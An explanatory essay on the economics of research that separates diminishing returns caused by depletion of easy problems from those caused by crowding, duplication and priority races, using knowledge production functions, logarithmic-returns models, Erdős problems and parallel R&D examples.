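# Do diminishing returns in research come from competition and duplication?

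## What is claimed when later researchers are said to achieve less?

Production has diminishing returns when a producer keeps adding one input, holds the rest fixed, and gets less extra output from each unit than from the one before. On a farm of fixed size, a tenth labourer usually raises the harvest by less than the ninth did. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, it is a mainstream but not universal view that research follows the same pattern. He gives the usual reason, which is that researchers make the easiest advances first. People often add a second reason, which is that as a field fills up, its members repeat each other's work or race one another to the same results.

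The claim that later researchers achieve less than earlier ones is ambiguous, because "achieve" can refer to several quantities and "later" to two quite different situations.

### What one researcher adds

This example uses invented figures for a small field in which the number of useful results per year depends on how many people work in it.

| Researchers | Total results per year | Added by the last to join | Results per researcher |
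|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 | 88 | 18 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 96 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 99 | 3 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 16.7 |

The *average return* is the field's total output divided by the number of researchers. The *marginal return* is what one more researcher adds to that total. With six researchers, the average is still 16.7 results a year, but the marginal return has dropped to 1. Publication counts would not show this, because the sixth researcher may well have published sixteen or seventeen results, like everyone else. Without the sixth researcher, colleagues would have published nearly all of those results that same year.

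The gap matters when people decide for themselves whether to join. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, modelled how much research and development an economy undertakes and how much it should. In their model, each small firm expects to earn the industry's average return, and firms keep entering until that average just covers their costs. Suppose a researcher in the invented field costs as much as 15 results are worth. The sixth researcher would still find it worthwhile to join, because their expected share would be 16.7 results, even though they would add only 1 to the total.

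Both of these quantities describe a single year. The *counterfactual return* is the difference a researcher makes, given what others would have found anyway, perhaps later. Suppose the first researcher in an empty field finds 40 results, all of which a team arriving a year later would have found. The marginal return in that first year is 40 results, but the counterfactual return is having them a year sooner. That may be worth a great deal if they are treatments for a deadly disease, and hardly anything if nobody was waiting for them. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work that nobody does now could never be done.

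Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this case to separate the discovery's enormous influence from the value of Scheele's having made it, which depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited. By these dates, the wait would have been about two years. For some other discoveries, nobody else was close. The post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* recommends these "singular" cases as models for researchers who want to make discoveries that would otherwise come much later.

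### More colleagues, or more past work

Someone who joins a brand-new field on its first day, as its hundredth member, has ninety-nine colleagues and no earlier work to contend with. Someone who replaces a retiring member of a century-old field leaves the number of researchers unchanged, but comes after a hundred years of results. People who hold that returns diminish usually expect both newcomers to achieve less than the founders did, but for almost entirely different reasons.

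The hundredth founding member may suffer from *crowding*, which here means any fall in output per researcher caused by the number working at the same time. One cause is *duplication*, in which two or more researchers produce the same result when one would have been enough. Jones and Williams, who call the general effect "stepping on toes", describe both accidental and deliberate duplication. Two engineers may hit on the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing of each other, or several firms may knowingly run parallel programmes to build a more powerful computer chip because the first to finish will get a patent or a head start in the market. The deliberate kind is a *priority race*, a competition to be first in which most of the credit goes to the winner. In universities, the prize is more often reputation than a patent.

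The replacement in the old field may suffer from *depletion*, the fall in returns that occurs because the easiest or most valuable problems have already been solved. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares research to fishing in a pond that holds only a hundred fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. He suggests that people may discover the most obvious ideas first. Past discoveries also have an opposite effect, which economists call "standing on shoulders", because they give later researchers methods, instruments and facts that their predecessors lacked. Both effects apply to a researcher who arrives late in a field's history, so arriving late does not by itself determine whether productivity rises or falls.

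MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) draw the same distinction between the two kinds of diminishing returns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on how AI might speed up research. "Fishing out" depends on how much progress a field has already made, while "stepping on toes" depends on how much effort people add in parallel.

### The knowledge production function

Economists put both effects into one equation, the *knowledge production function*:

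dA/dt = ν · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the existing stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, S is the number of researchers (which Jones adjusts for skill in the 2004 chapter), and ν is a constant that sets the units. The equation belongs to a line of work that goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), which modified an earlier growth model by Paul Romer. Romer in effect set φ at 1, so that a constant number of researchers would raise the stock of knowledge by a constant percentage every year.

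The *crowding exponent*, λ (lambda), measures how output responds to having more researchers at one time, with the stock of knowledge held fixed. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and there is no crowding. If λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers. With λ at 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up discovery only about thirtyfold.

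The *knowledge exponent*, φ (phi), measures the net effect of existing knowledge on new discovery, with the number of researchers held fixed. A positive φ means that the help from past work outweighs depletion, and a negative φ means the opposite. If φ is −1, doubling the stock of knowledge halves what the same group of people can add in a year. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel out, though both may still be present.

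In the equation, the average return at any moment is ν · S^(λ−1) · A^φ, and the marginal return is λ times the average. The average return therefore falls as researchers join if λ is below 1, and it falls as knowledge accumulates if φ is below 0. The equation is a convenient approximation for large research efforts. It does not fit the invented field of six people, where the marginal return fell from 100% of the average to 6% of it, because a constant λ would keep that ratio fixed. The equation also does not identify the cause of a low λ. Jones suggests duplication as the likely reason, but anything that made parallel effort less effective would lower λ in the same way.

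The table compares three ways a field could use 100 researcher-years, to show how differently the exponents behave. In both the middle and last columns, ν is 1. In the middle column, there is crowding but past work has no effect (λ = 0.5, φ = 0). In the last column, there is no crowding, but past work makes discovery harder (λ = 1, φ = −1, with a starting stock of 10).

| Plan | New knowledge, crowding only | New knowledge, depletion only |
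|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers for 1 year | 10 | 7.3 |
| 10 researchers for 10 years | 31.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 researcher for 100 years | 100 | 7.3 |

If crowding is the only problem, the schedule changes the final total tenfold, and a lone researcher is as productive in the last year as in the first. If depletion is the only problem, the schedule doesn't affect the total, because the output of each researcher-year depends on how much effort came before it. The first 50 researcher-years add 4.1 units and the second 50 add 3.2, whether each 50 takes six months or half a century.

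Someone who says that research is "getting harder" may mean that each researcher produces less percentage growth in knowledge as the stock of knowledge grows, which happens whenever φ is below 1. Or they may be making the much stronger claim that each researcher adds a smaller amount of new knowledge, which happens only when φ is below 0. If φ is 0.5, for example, and the stock of knowledge doubles, each researcher adds 41% more new knowledge than before, but the percentage growth each produces falls by 29%. Many economists track percentage growth, and for that purpose MacAskill and Moorhouse write the equation with an exponent β, equal to 1 − φ, on the stock of knowledge. The two forms of the equation are mathematically equivalent.

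### The claim as an argument

With these terms the popular claim can be laid out in steps.

1. Researchers take the easiest or most valuable problems first. (Successive researchers.)
2. A solved problem stays solved, so those who come afterwards face harder or less valuable ones. (Successive researchers.)
3. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes produce the same result, and they do so more often as their number grows. (Simultaneous researchers.)
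4. They also compete to be first, and some of the effort goes into winning the race when it could have gone into a different problem. (Simultaneous researchers.)
5. Nothing else makes up for these losses. (Both.)

Therefore each further researcher adds less than the one before.

Two arguments here lead to the same conclusion. If step 5 holds, the conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone or from steps 3 and 4 alone. Showing that scientists almost never duplicate each other's work would therefore not affect the argument from depletion.

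People seldom state step 5, though the argument depends heavily on it. It could fail because later researchers build on earlier work (standing on shoulders), or because very small fields may work better as they grow. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats diminishing returns as the norm, but allows in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its career guide, that returns may increase while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue.

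Step 2 depends on the kind of problem. 80,000 Hours contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years and then the need returns, so the relevant spending is whatever falls within the same two years. A vaccine has to be invented only once, so the relevant quantity is all the effort ever put into finding it. Most research resembles the vaccine. But the nets complicate step 1. A charity with more nets to hand out in a given year sends the extra ones to places with less malaria, so the best opportunities can run short among people acting at the same time, even when nobody repeats anyone else's work.

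The conclusion could also appear true even if the first four steps were all false. If the most able people entered a field first, average output would fall as the field grew, even if the problems had become no harder and researchers were not hindering one another. This is a *selection effect*, and it looks much like the other causes in records of output per head.

### Why the cause matters

The claim matters most to people who choose what to work on by looking for gaps. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticizes diminishing marginal returns and low-hanging fruit as working assumptions of research in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. These assumptions support what one may call the neglectedness heuristic, which favors the problem that fewer people are working on, other things being equal. According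 to the chapter by 80,000 Hours, if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

The number is the product of three terms, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how far one more person or dollar goes towards that doubling. One recruit enlarges a field of ten by 10% and a field of a thousand by 0.1%. This much is true by definition. The assumption about the world is that a doubling solves about the same fraction of the problem however large the field already is, a pattern known as *logarithmic returns*. If so, doubling spending from $1 billion a year produces as much progress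 as doubling it from $10 billion, at a tenth of the cost. By the organisation's figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which makes the second problem more than a thousand times as neglected.

80,000 Hours justifies the heuristic by saying that people take the best opportunities first. This is a claim about successive researchers, since depletion depends on all the work ever done, but the scoring table measures simultaneous research by counting this year's spending and staff. Current and past work go together in a field that has grown steadily, but not in every field. An old field that most of its researchers have left would score as neglected although its easy problems may be long gone, and a young field that has filled up in a few years would score as crowded despite having little past work. The career guide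 partly addresses this by telling readers to ask how long people have been working on a problem as well as how many do so now, and it notes that efforts against nuclear war date from the 1950s while those on AI risk are much more recent.

Another defence of the heuristic does not rest on diminishing returns. Donny Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an area others neglect now is also unlikely to get their attention later, so a newcomer's work there is less likely to be something that would have happened anyway. This argument is about counterfactual return, and it could hold even in a field where every researcher was exactly as productive as the last. But as 80,000 Hours concedes for the heuristic in general, neglect is a good sign only if other people stay away for bad reasons. They may have looked at the problem and judged it hopeless.

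Funders and research managers also need to know the cause, because the remedies differ. They can reduce duplication by getting people to announce projects early, publish failures and divide the problems among themselves, each of which raises what the same number of researchers produce. They can discourage priority races by changing what they reward. Spreading the work over more years also helps when crowding is the cause, as the table of researcher-years showed. But if the cause is depletion, the easy problems have already been solved, and none of these measures makes the remaining ones easier. A funder then has to pay for better tools, open up a new set of problems, or accept the lower return.

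## Would returns diminish if no two researchers did the same work?

Depletion of problems can lower returns even in a field with a single researcher, who has no competitors and no one else's work to duplicate. How fast returns fall depends on how hard the problems are, how valuable they are, and the order in which researchers work on them.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes a rule for areas with many dissimilar problems that need solving only once, under which each doubling of the total resources spent tends to add about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law (the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) is one, meaning that it is a good first approximation over a reasonable range.

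### Why each doubling adds about the same

In the model from which Cotton-Barratt derives the law, every problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of work it takes, and a benefit. He makes three assumptions about them:

- Difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so there are about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000.
- Hard problems are on average worth neither more nor less than easy ones.
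- Benefits are not too heavy-tailed, which means that no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

The order in which researchers work on problems depends on what they know. If they know the difficulty and benefit of every problem, they can start with those that have the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know only the difficulties, they can start with the easiest. If they know neither, they can work on all the open problems in parallel, with equal effort on each. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their efficiency to fall between that of choosing problems by benefit-cost ratio and that of working on all of them in parallel.

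The argument is simplest when researchers start with the easiest problems. Suppose ten problems take a day each, ten take two days, ten take four, and so on, with the same average benefit per problem in every group. The first four groups take 10, 20, 40 and 80 days, or 150 in total. The next group takes 160 days, which roughly doubles the total effort but solves only ten more problems. Each doubling of effort therefore solves ten more problems, so the marginal return is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. After ten times as much work, one more day produces a tenth as much benefit.

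Choosing the problems with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty leads to a similar result. If difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, the ratios also vary over several orders of magnitude. Across a middle range of ratios, each group of problems with similar ratios then offers about the same total benefit but takes more work than the group before.

### A field of 100 problems

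Cotton-Barratt's own example has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest takes 125 units and the whole set takes 2,610. (His post gives 2,484, which is the sum for 99 problems.) Because the benefits are equal, starting with the best ratio and starting with the easiest come to the same thing. Under either rule, the number of problems that R units of effort solve is

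n = ln(1 + R/20) / ln(1.05), rounded down.

The first 200 units solve 49 problems, or about one for every 4 units. The next 800 solve only 31, or about one for every 26, even though no two researchers do the same work.

| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort in the table adds 13 or 14 solved problems. Parallel work starts more slowly because most of the effort initially goes into problems that remain unsolved. After 200 units of work, about 176 have gone into the 84 problems still unsolved. That effort leaves less work to do on those problems later, so returns fall more gradually. By Cotton-Barratt's figures, parallel work solves 58 problems with 1,000 units and 81 with 2,000. The marginal return at 1,000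 units is about a quarter of what it was at 200, compared with a fifth if returns were logarithmic. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 for logarithmic returns.

The gap shrinks in a larger field. With 200 problems instead of 100, the fall between 1,000 and 2,000 units is a factor of 1.9. The gap arises because researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often outside special cases such as the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts a family of algebraic objects into types. He says that in most fields more work leads to more open questions, some of which may be easy.

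In the knowledge production function, the easiest-first example has a λ of 1, because there is no crowding, but its φ isn't constant. Each solved problem makes the next one take 5% more effort, whereas a constant negative φ would raise the effort required by a fixed percentage each time the stock of knowledge doubled. A constant φ below 0 leads to a power law, in which knowledge eventually grows in proportion to total effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is −1, for example, knowledge eventually grows with the square root of effort. Returns diminish in both cases, but for large amounts of effort they diminish faster in the easiest-first example, where knowledge grows logarithmically.

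### If nobody can tell which problems are easy

Researchers could also pick problems at random and finish whatever they start. In the field of 100 problems, they would then solve about 8 with the first 200 units, about 30 with the next 800 and about 38 with the 1,000 after that. This is a steady rate of about one problem for every 26 units, so returns would not diminish until the problems ran out. For depletion to reduce returns before then, problems must vary widely in difficulty and the easier ones must tend to be solved first.

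Easy problems can be solved first without anyone recognising them in advance. If researchers work on many problems in parallel with equal effort, the easy ones are solved first. Researchers who drop a stubborn problem and try another will also tend to solve the easy ones first, but they can't sort problems reliably this way. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who spends resources to think up new approaches to a problem and divides effort among them. Some approaches can never work, and those that can take longer to succeed on a hard problem, so a failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. The solver does best to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier. If the difficulty were known, the solver would have no reason to return to an abandoned approach. Wu's solver has only one problem, but researchers choosing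 among many face the same ambiguity when deciding whether to give up on one.

Random search can also produce diminishing returns, as Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) show in *NOVA* for AI systems that generate candidate results, check them, and retrain on the ones they accept. In this model, some valid results are more likely to turn up than others, even though no one ranks the problems, so the system usually finds the likely ones early and then keeps finding them again. Suppose the probability of the k-th most likely result is proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. Under conditions that keep the system exploring, finding D different results then takes effort proportional to D^α. If α is 2, finding ten times as many results takes a hundred times the effort, which is the square-root law again.

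The result is purely theoretical and applies only partly to human research. In the model, much of the extra work comes from regenerating results the system already has, whereas a mathematician can often look them up. Still, this repetition is not duplication among colleagues, because it would occur even in a single system working alone.

Paul Erdős's problems provide some evidence on how well mathematicians find the easy problems. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of questions that a public website now collects. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them in January 2026, and that people generally regard these as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397, supposedly open, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem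 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whose second author curates the website, many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the site made them popular. Their solutions were straightforward modifications of familiar techniques, but there were exceptions among the problems AI solved, including the unit distance conjecture.

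Some easy problems therefore stayed open for decades while mathematicians solved much harder ones. This counts against a strict easiest-first order, but it fits the best-ratio rule reasonably well, because a problem that hardly anyone cares about may not be worth even a small effort. These cases also don't show how common such problems are. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a screening that produced 13 results from 700 Erdős problems labelled open. It warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions already in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open.

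### If a few discoveries matter most

If researchers know each problem's benefits and costs and start with the best ratio, the marginal return can't rise while the set of problems stays the same, because each problem they choose has a ratio no better than the last. If they know only how difficult each problem is, returns depend largely on whether harder problems are worth more. If a problem that is twice as hard is always worth twice as much, every unit of effort yields the same benefit, whatever order people work in. If the easiest breakthroughs have the biggest benefits, as Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes the case, returns fall faster than the logarithmic law implies.

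A single huge discovery makes the order matter even more. Suppose the 80th problem in the field of 100 is worth 500 times as much as each of the others and takes 47 units of effort to solve. Researchers who recognise its value solve it first, so their first 200 units of effort bring benefits of 544, while the next 800 bring 35. Researchers who see only the difficulties reach it late. Their first 200 units bring 49 and the next 800 bring 530, so later researchers achieve far more than earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases from the law because returns would jump near the big discovery. For these he recommends a model of one problem of unknown difficulty, or a hybrid of that model and the law.

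### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt uses a threshold to describe the work needed for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Effort achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold, and then the problem is completely solved. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten.

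A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude between a lower bound x and an upper bound y as equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The second researcher-year alone adds about 7.5 points, but after the first 1,000 researcher-years, it takes another 1,000 to add as much.

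These expected returns are logarithmic. They fall because each further year covers a smaller part of the range in which the threshold might lie. Easy problems haven't been depleted, since there is only one problem and it is still unsolved. The actual return is zero until the last bit of effort completes the solution, so the history of one solved problem is a single step, from which we can't tell whether the expected returns were logarithmic. In a field with many problems, the steps add up to an observable curve. A reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the logarithmic model as essentially a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. It adds that a much smaller class of problems has logarithmic observed returns, because many small contributions solve them.

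The chance of success also falls as failures accumulate. After 100 researcher-years without success in the example above, the chance that the next one succeeds is about 0.22%. After 1,000, it is about 0.04%. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar pattern from a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. After z units of work without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z, where α is a constant that depends on how likely very high difficulties are.

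The width of the range also matters. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, another forum post, applies the same formula to problems whose value comes almost entirely at the end. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of two orders of magnitude, doubling effort inside that range adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If the range covers six orders of magnitude, doubling effort adds only 5. People who treat their best guess of the difficulty as certain may therefore greatly overestimate the chance that their own effort will be decisive. The post gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which might have looked six months away to Fermat but took more than three centuries to prove.

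### When a problem has a minimum cost

The logarithmic pattern fails if people know that a large amount of work must come before any success. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a task with a routine part of 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. If the unknown part lies between 1 and 10,000 units, as before, the doublings look like this:

| Total effort rises | Added chance of success |
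|---|---|
| from 500 to 1,000 | 0% |
| from 1,000 to 2,000 | 75% |
| from 2,000 to 4,000 | 12% |

Returns increase sharply before they diminish. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the Covid vaccine as a real example. Nobody had worked on the vaccine when the disease appeared, so it was as neglected as a problem can be. But raising spending from $1 million to $2 million gave no appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did give an appreciable chance.

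The objection is strong against the assumption that the first dollar always does the most good. It is weaker when others are certain to pay the rest of the minimum, because early work can then lead to a solution sooner. Early work may also regain some of its expected value by attracting later funding. In the Covid case, however, much more money was coming regardless of what the first few million achieved.

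The post lists other exceptions. Hauling away a huge pile of rubbish has roughly constant returns, since each truckload costs about the same as the last. Teleportation may be impossible, and nobody has a plan for developing it even if it isn't, so doubling the effort would probably achieve nothing. Another reader, who looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found nobody to fund, points out that a very neglected problem may have no organisations that could use the money.

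### Evidence from the history of science

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher, argued for logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Cotton-Barratt explains that Rescher started by observing that the number of first-rate discoveries rises linearly over time while resources grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Rescher attributed these returns to the limits of scientific instruments. He also held that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*. Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithmic law from a model before he found Rescher's data, which makes the agreement somewhat more impressive than if he had built the model to fit them.

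The inference from Rescher's pattern is still fragile. In the online discussion *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs*, a reader objects to similar arguments on the grounds that inputs can outgrow returns under a quadratic relation as well as an exponential one. A perfectly constant number of discoveries per year would rule out the quadratic relation, but telling the two apart takes good data. If resources grew by 3% a year and discoveries followed the square root of total effort, yearly discoveries would rise by about 1.5% a year, or 56% over thirty years. A slight tightening of the standard for "first-rate" could hide that increase.

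Even a perfectly straight line would not identify depletion as the cause. When resources grow exponentially at a constant rate, current annual effort and total past effort double in the same time. So crowding alone would produce the same line in a field where only a fixed number of discoveries could happen each year, however many people tried. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models another possible cause. Even if easy problems don't run out, progress per researcher falls in this model as the community grows, because people must spend more of their time absorbing what others have found.

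Cotton-Barratt also cites new drug approvals in the United States, whose number has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising spending. But he accepts that depletion may not be the whole explanation, since stricter approval requirements could have the same effect.

He also applies the law to experience curves, in which production costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. He assumes that spending on efficiency is proportional to production and that improvements multiply, so two advances that each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter. On these assumptions, the same law accounts for both the rapid progress of computer chips and the slow progress of drug discovery. This breadth makes the law harder to refute, because it predicts a logarithmic rise in the number of drugs but a steady percentage fall in the cost of chips, and so its prediction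 depends heavily on how one measures output.

The most direct data come from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the number of people working in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law fitted except in the early phases, where a square-root law, under which returns still diminish but more slowly, fitted better. The two disciplines showed the same pattern, although physics depends on experiments and mathematics does not. This makes Rescher's explanation based on instruments look incomplete at best.

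Wagner-Döbler's data support the general pattern better than the exact formula. The relation between investment and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. He found constant or increasing returns when he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, and diminishing returns only under a demanding standard of quality. Cotton-Barratt himself is unsure how well a count of eminent contributors measures progress, since a field can produce fewer eminent people per head and still learn as much from each member.

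### Foragers around a camp

Scott Alexander's essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a foraging analogy to explain depletion and predict who makes discoveries. Foragers at a new camp first gather the food right beside it, so later foragers have to walk further to find any. Each forager has only a day, which stands for a scientist's lifetime, and the walk stands for the time it takes to learn what others already know.

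In Alexander's figures, untouched ground yields 100 points an hour. The first forager gathers for twelve hours and collects 1,200 points. A later one walks for six hours to reach half-depleted ground, gathers for the other six, and collects 300. Of the 900 points lost, 600 are due to the walk and 300 to the poorer ground. This loss would occur even if no two people searched the same place on the same day. The walk represents the years of training a researcher needs before starting on a problem, which Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out.

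Alexander draws five predictions from the picture:

- Early scientists should make more and larger discoveries than later ones.
- Amateurs should do relatively well early in a field's history and then fall behind. Near a fresh camp, someone who forages for two hours a day finds a sixth as much as a full-time forager. Once the nearby ground is 99% bare, the part-timer gets 2 points and the full-timer, who can walk three hours to better ground, gets 450.
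- Scientists should make their great discoveries at older ages as a field matures.
- These trends should be slower for the most brilliant people, who learn faster and notice things that others missed. In the picture, they are tall foragers who can reach fruit that nobody has picked close to camp.
- The trends should not apply to fields that earlier generations had no means of entering.

The prediction about age has some support. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg, whom Alexander quotes, found that physicists who won a Nobel Prize for work done since 1980 were on average 48 when they did it, whereas young physicists were prominent in the 1920s and 1930s. But age is a poor test of depletion, because older scientists may control the laboratories and receive the credit. The decline of amateurs could likewise come from a growing demand for credentials. Alexander guesses that these trends are about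 75% mechanical and 25% political, but admits that he has not done the work to separate the two.

New fields could provide a sharper test, because they can be crowded while most of their problems are still untouched. If depletion lowers returns, researchers in such a field should do well despite having many colleagues. Alexander compares this to foragers who discover a cave full of mushrooms just outside the camp. His example is machine learning, where exciting discoveries seemed frequent to him and earlier generations had lacked the necessary computers. He expected its great discoveries to come from younger people, but many winners of its top prizes were older researchers with long careers in the field's precursors. He could not tell whether the prediction had failed or prizes were a poor way to test it.

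## How much does duplicated work cost a field?

Duplication can make returns diminish even if there is no depletion. To isolate it, suppose that a field has M problems, all equally valuable, and that each takes one researcher a year. If k researchers each pick a problem at random, without knowing what the others have picked, the number they can expect to solve is

M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^k).

Each researcher passes over any given problem with probability 1 − 1/M, so all k researchers pass over it with probability (1 − 1/M)^k. The chance that at least one of them solves it is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/M)^k, and multiplying this by M gives the expected number of problems solved across the field.

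With 100 problems, 50 researchers solve about 39.5, 100 solve 63.4 and 200 solve 86.6. One more researcher adds a result only by picking a problem that nobody else has picked. The 51st researcher has a 61% chance of doing so, the 101st has a 37% chance and the 201st has a 13% chance. If someone assigns the problems instead, each of the first 100 researchers solves a different one, so returns are constant until the problems run out.

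### Equal and unequal problems

The next table compares four fields, each with 100 problems worth 200 in total. In the first two, every problem is worth 2. In the other two, 50 problems are worth 3 and 50 are worth 1.

| Problems | How researchers choose | Value from 50 researchers | From 100 | From 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Coordinated | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Equal | Each at random | 79 | 127 | 173 |
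| Unequal | Coordinated, best first | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Unequal | Each at random among the 50 best | 95 | 130 | 147 |

Only the first field avoids diminishing returns before its problems run out. Nobody in the third field repeats anyone else's work, but the second 50 researchers add only a third as much as the first 50 because the best problems are already taken.

In the last field, returns fall because of duplication, and the unequal values make it worse by drawing everyone to the same half of the problems. If these researchers could not tell which problems were best and chose among all 100, they would produce the same values as in the second row. Recognising the best problems therefore raises the output of a group of 50 from 79 to 95, but lowers the output of a group of 200 from 173 to 147. If everyone chose a single best problem, all but one of them would waste the year.

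Scientists seem to gather around promising problems. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how researchers choose projects, and the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most entrants. Their data come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

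Gabrovski (2017), in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, uses the random-choice formula to model a whole economy. Firms choose among equally profitable ideas and keep their choices secret, so they cannot avoid choosing the same ones. If there are many firms and many ideas, with θ firms per idea, the share of ideas that nobody tries is e^(−θ), and the share of the firms' work that is redundant is 1 − (1 − e^(−θ))/θ. Gabrovski fits the model to American data and gets a θ of about 1.09, which means that 39% of innovations duplicate another firm's and 34% of ideas go untried.

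In this model, untried ideas matter more than duplicated work. Perfect coordination would be worth as much to consumers as a 13% rise in consumption, and more than 10 of the 13 percentage points come from ideas that firms would otherwise miss. Each successful idea also opens up new ones, so missing it slows later growth. A planner who could choose the number of firms but not assign them to ideas would accept even more duplication, 52%, to leave fewer ideas untried.

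The 39%, however, is about the share of patent applications that fail, and Gabrovski treats every failed application as a duplicate. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence, notes that applications also fail because the invention is too obvious, the applicant discloses too little, or the material isn't patentable.

### Several attempts at one problem

In the examples so far, anyone who works on a problem solves it. If success is uncertain, a second team may succeed where the first fails. When each of n attempts has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

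1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2), five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. Returns diminish here too, since the tenth attempt matters only if the other nine fail, and so adds only 2.7 percentage points. It may still be a good investment if the solution is worth more than about 37 times the cost of an attempt.

Additional attempts add much less when they share an assumption. Suppose every team relies on the same theory, which has a 40% chance of being right. Each attempt succeeds half the time if the theory is right and always fails if it is wrong. A single attempt still has a 20% chance of success, but five now have a 39% chance, instead of the 67% they would have if they were independent. Ten have just under 40%, and more attempts can never raise the chance above that. A funder would do better to back a team with a different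 theory, even one that looked somewhat less likely to succeed.

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson worked out when parallel attempts are worth paying for. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test shows whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good one if there is one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month of waiting.

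| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second costs $10 million but often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. If delay also costs money, building three is best.

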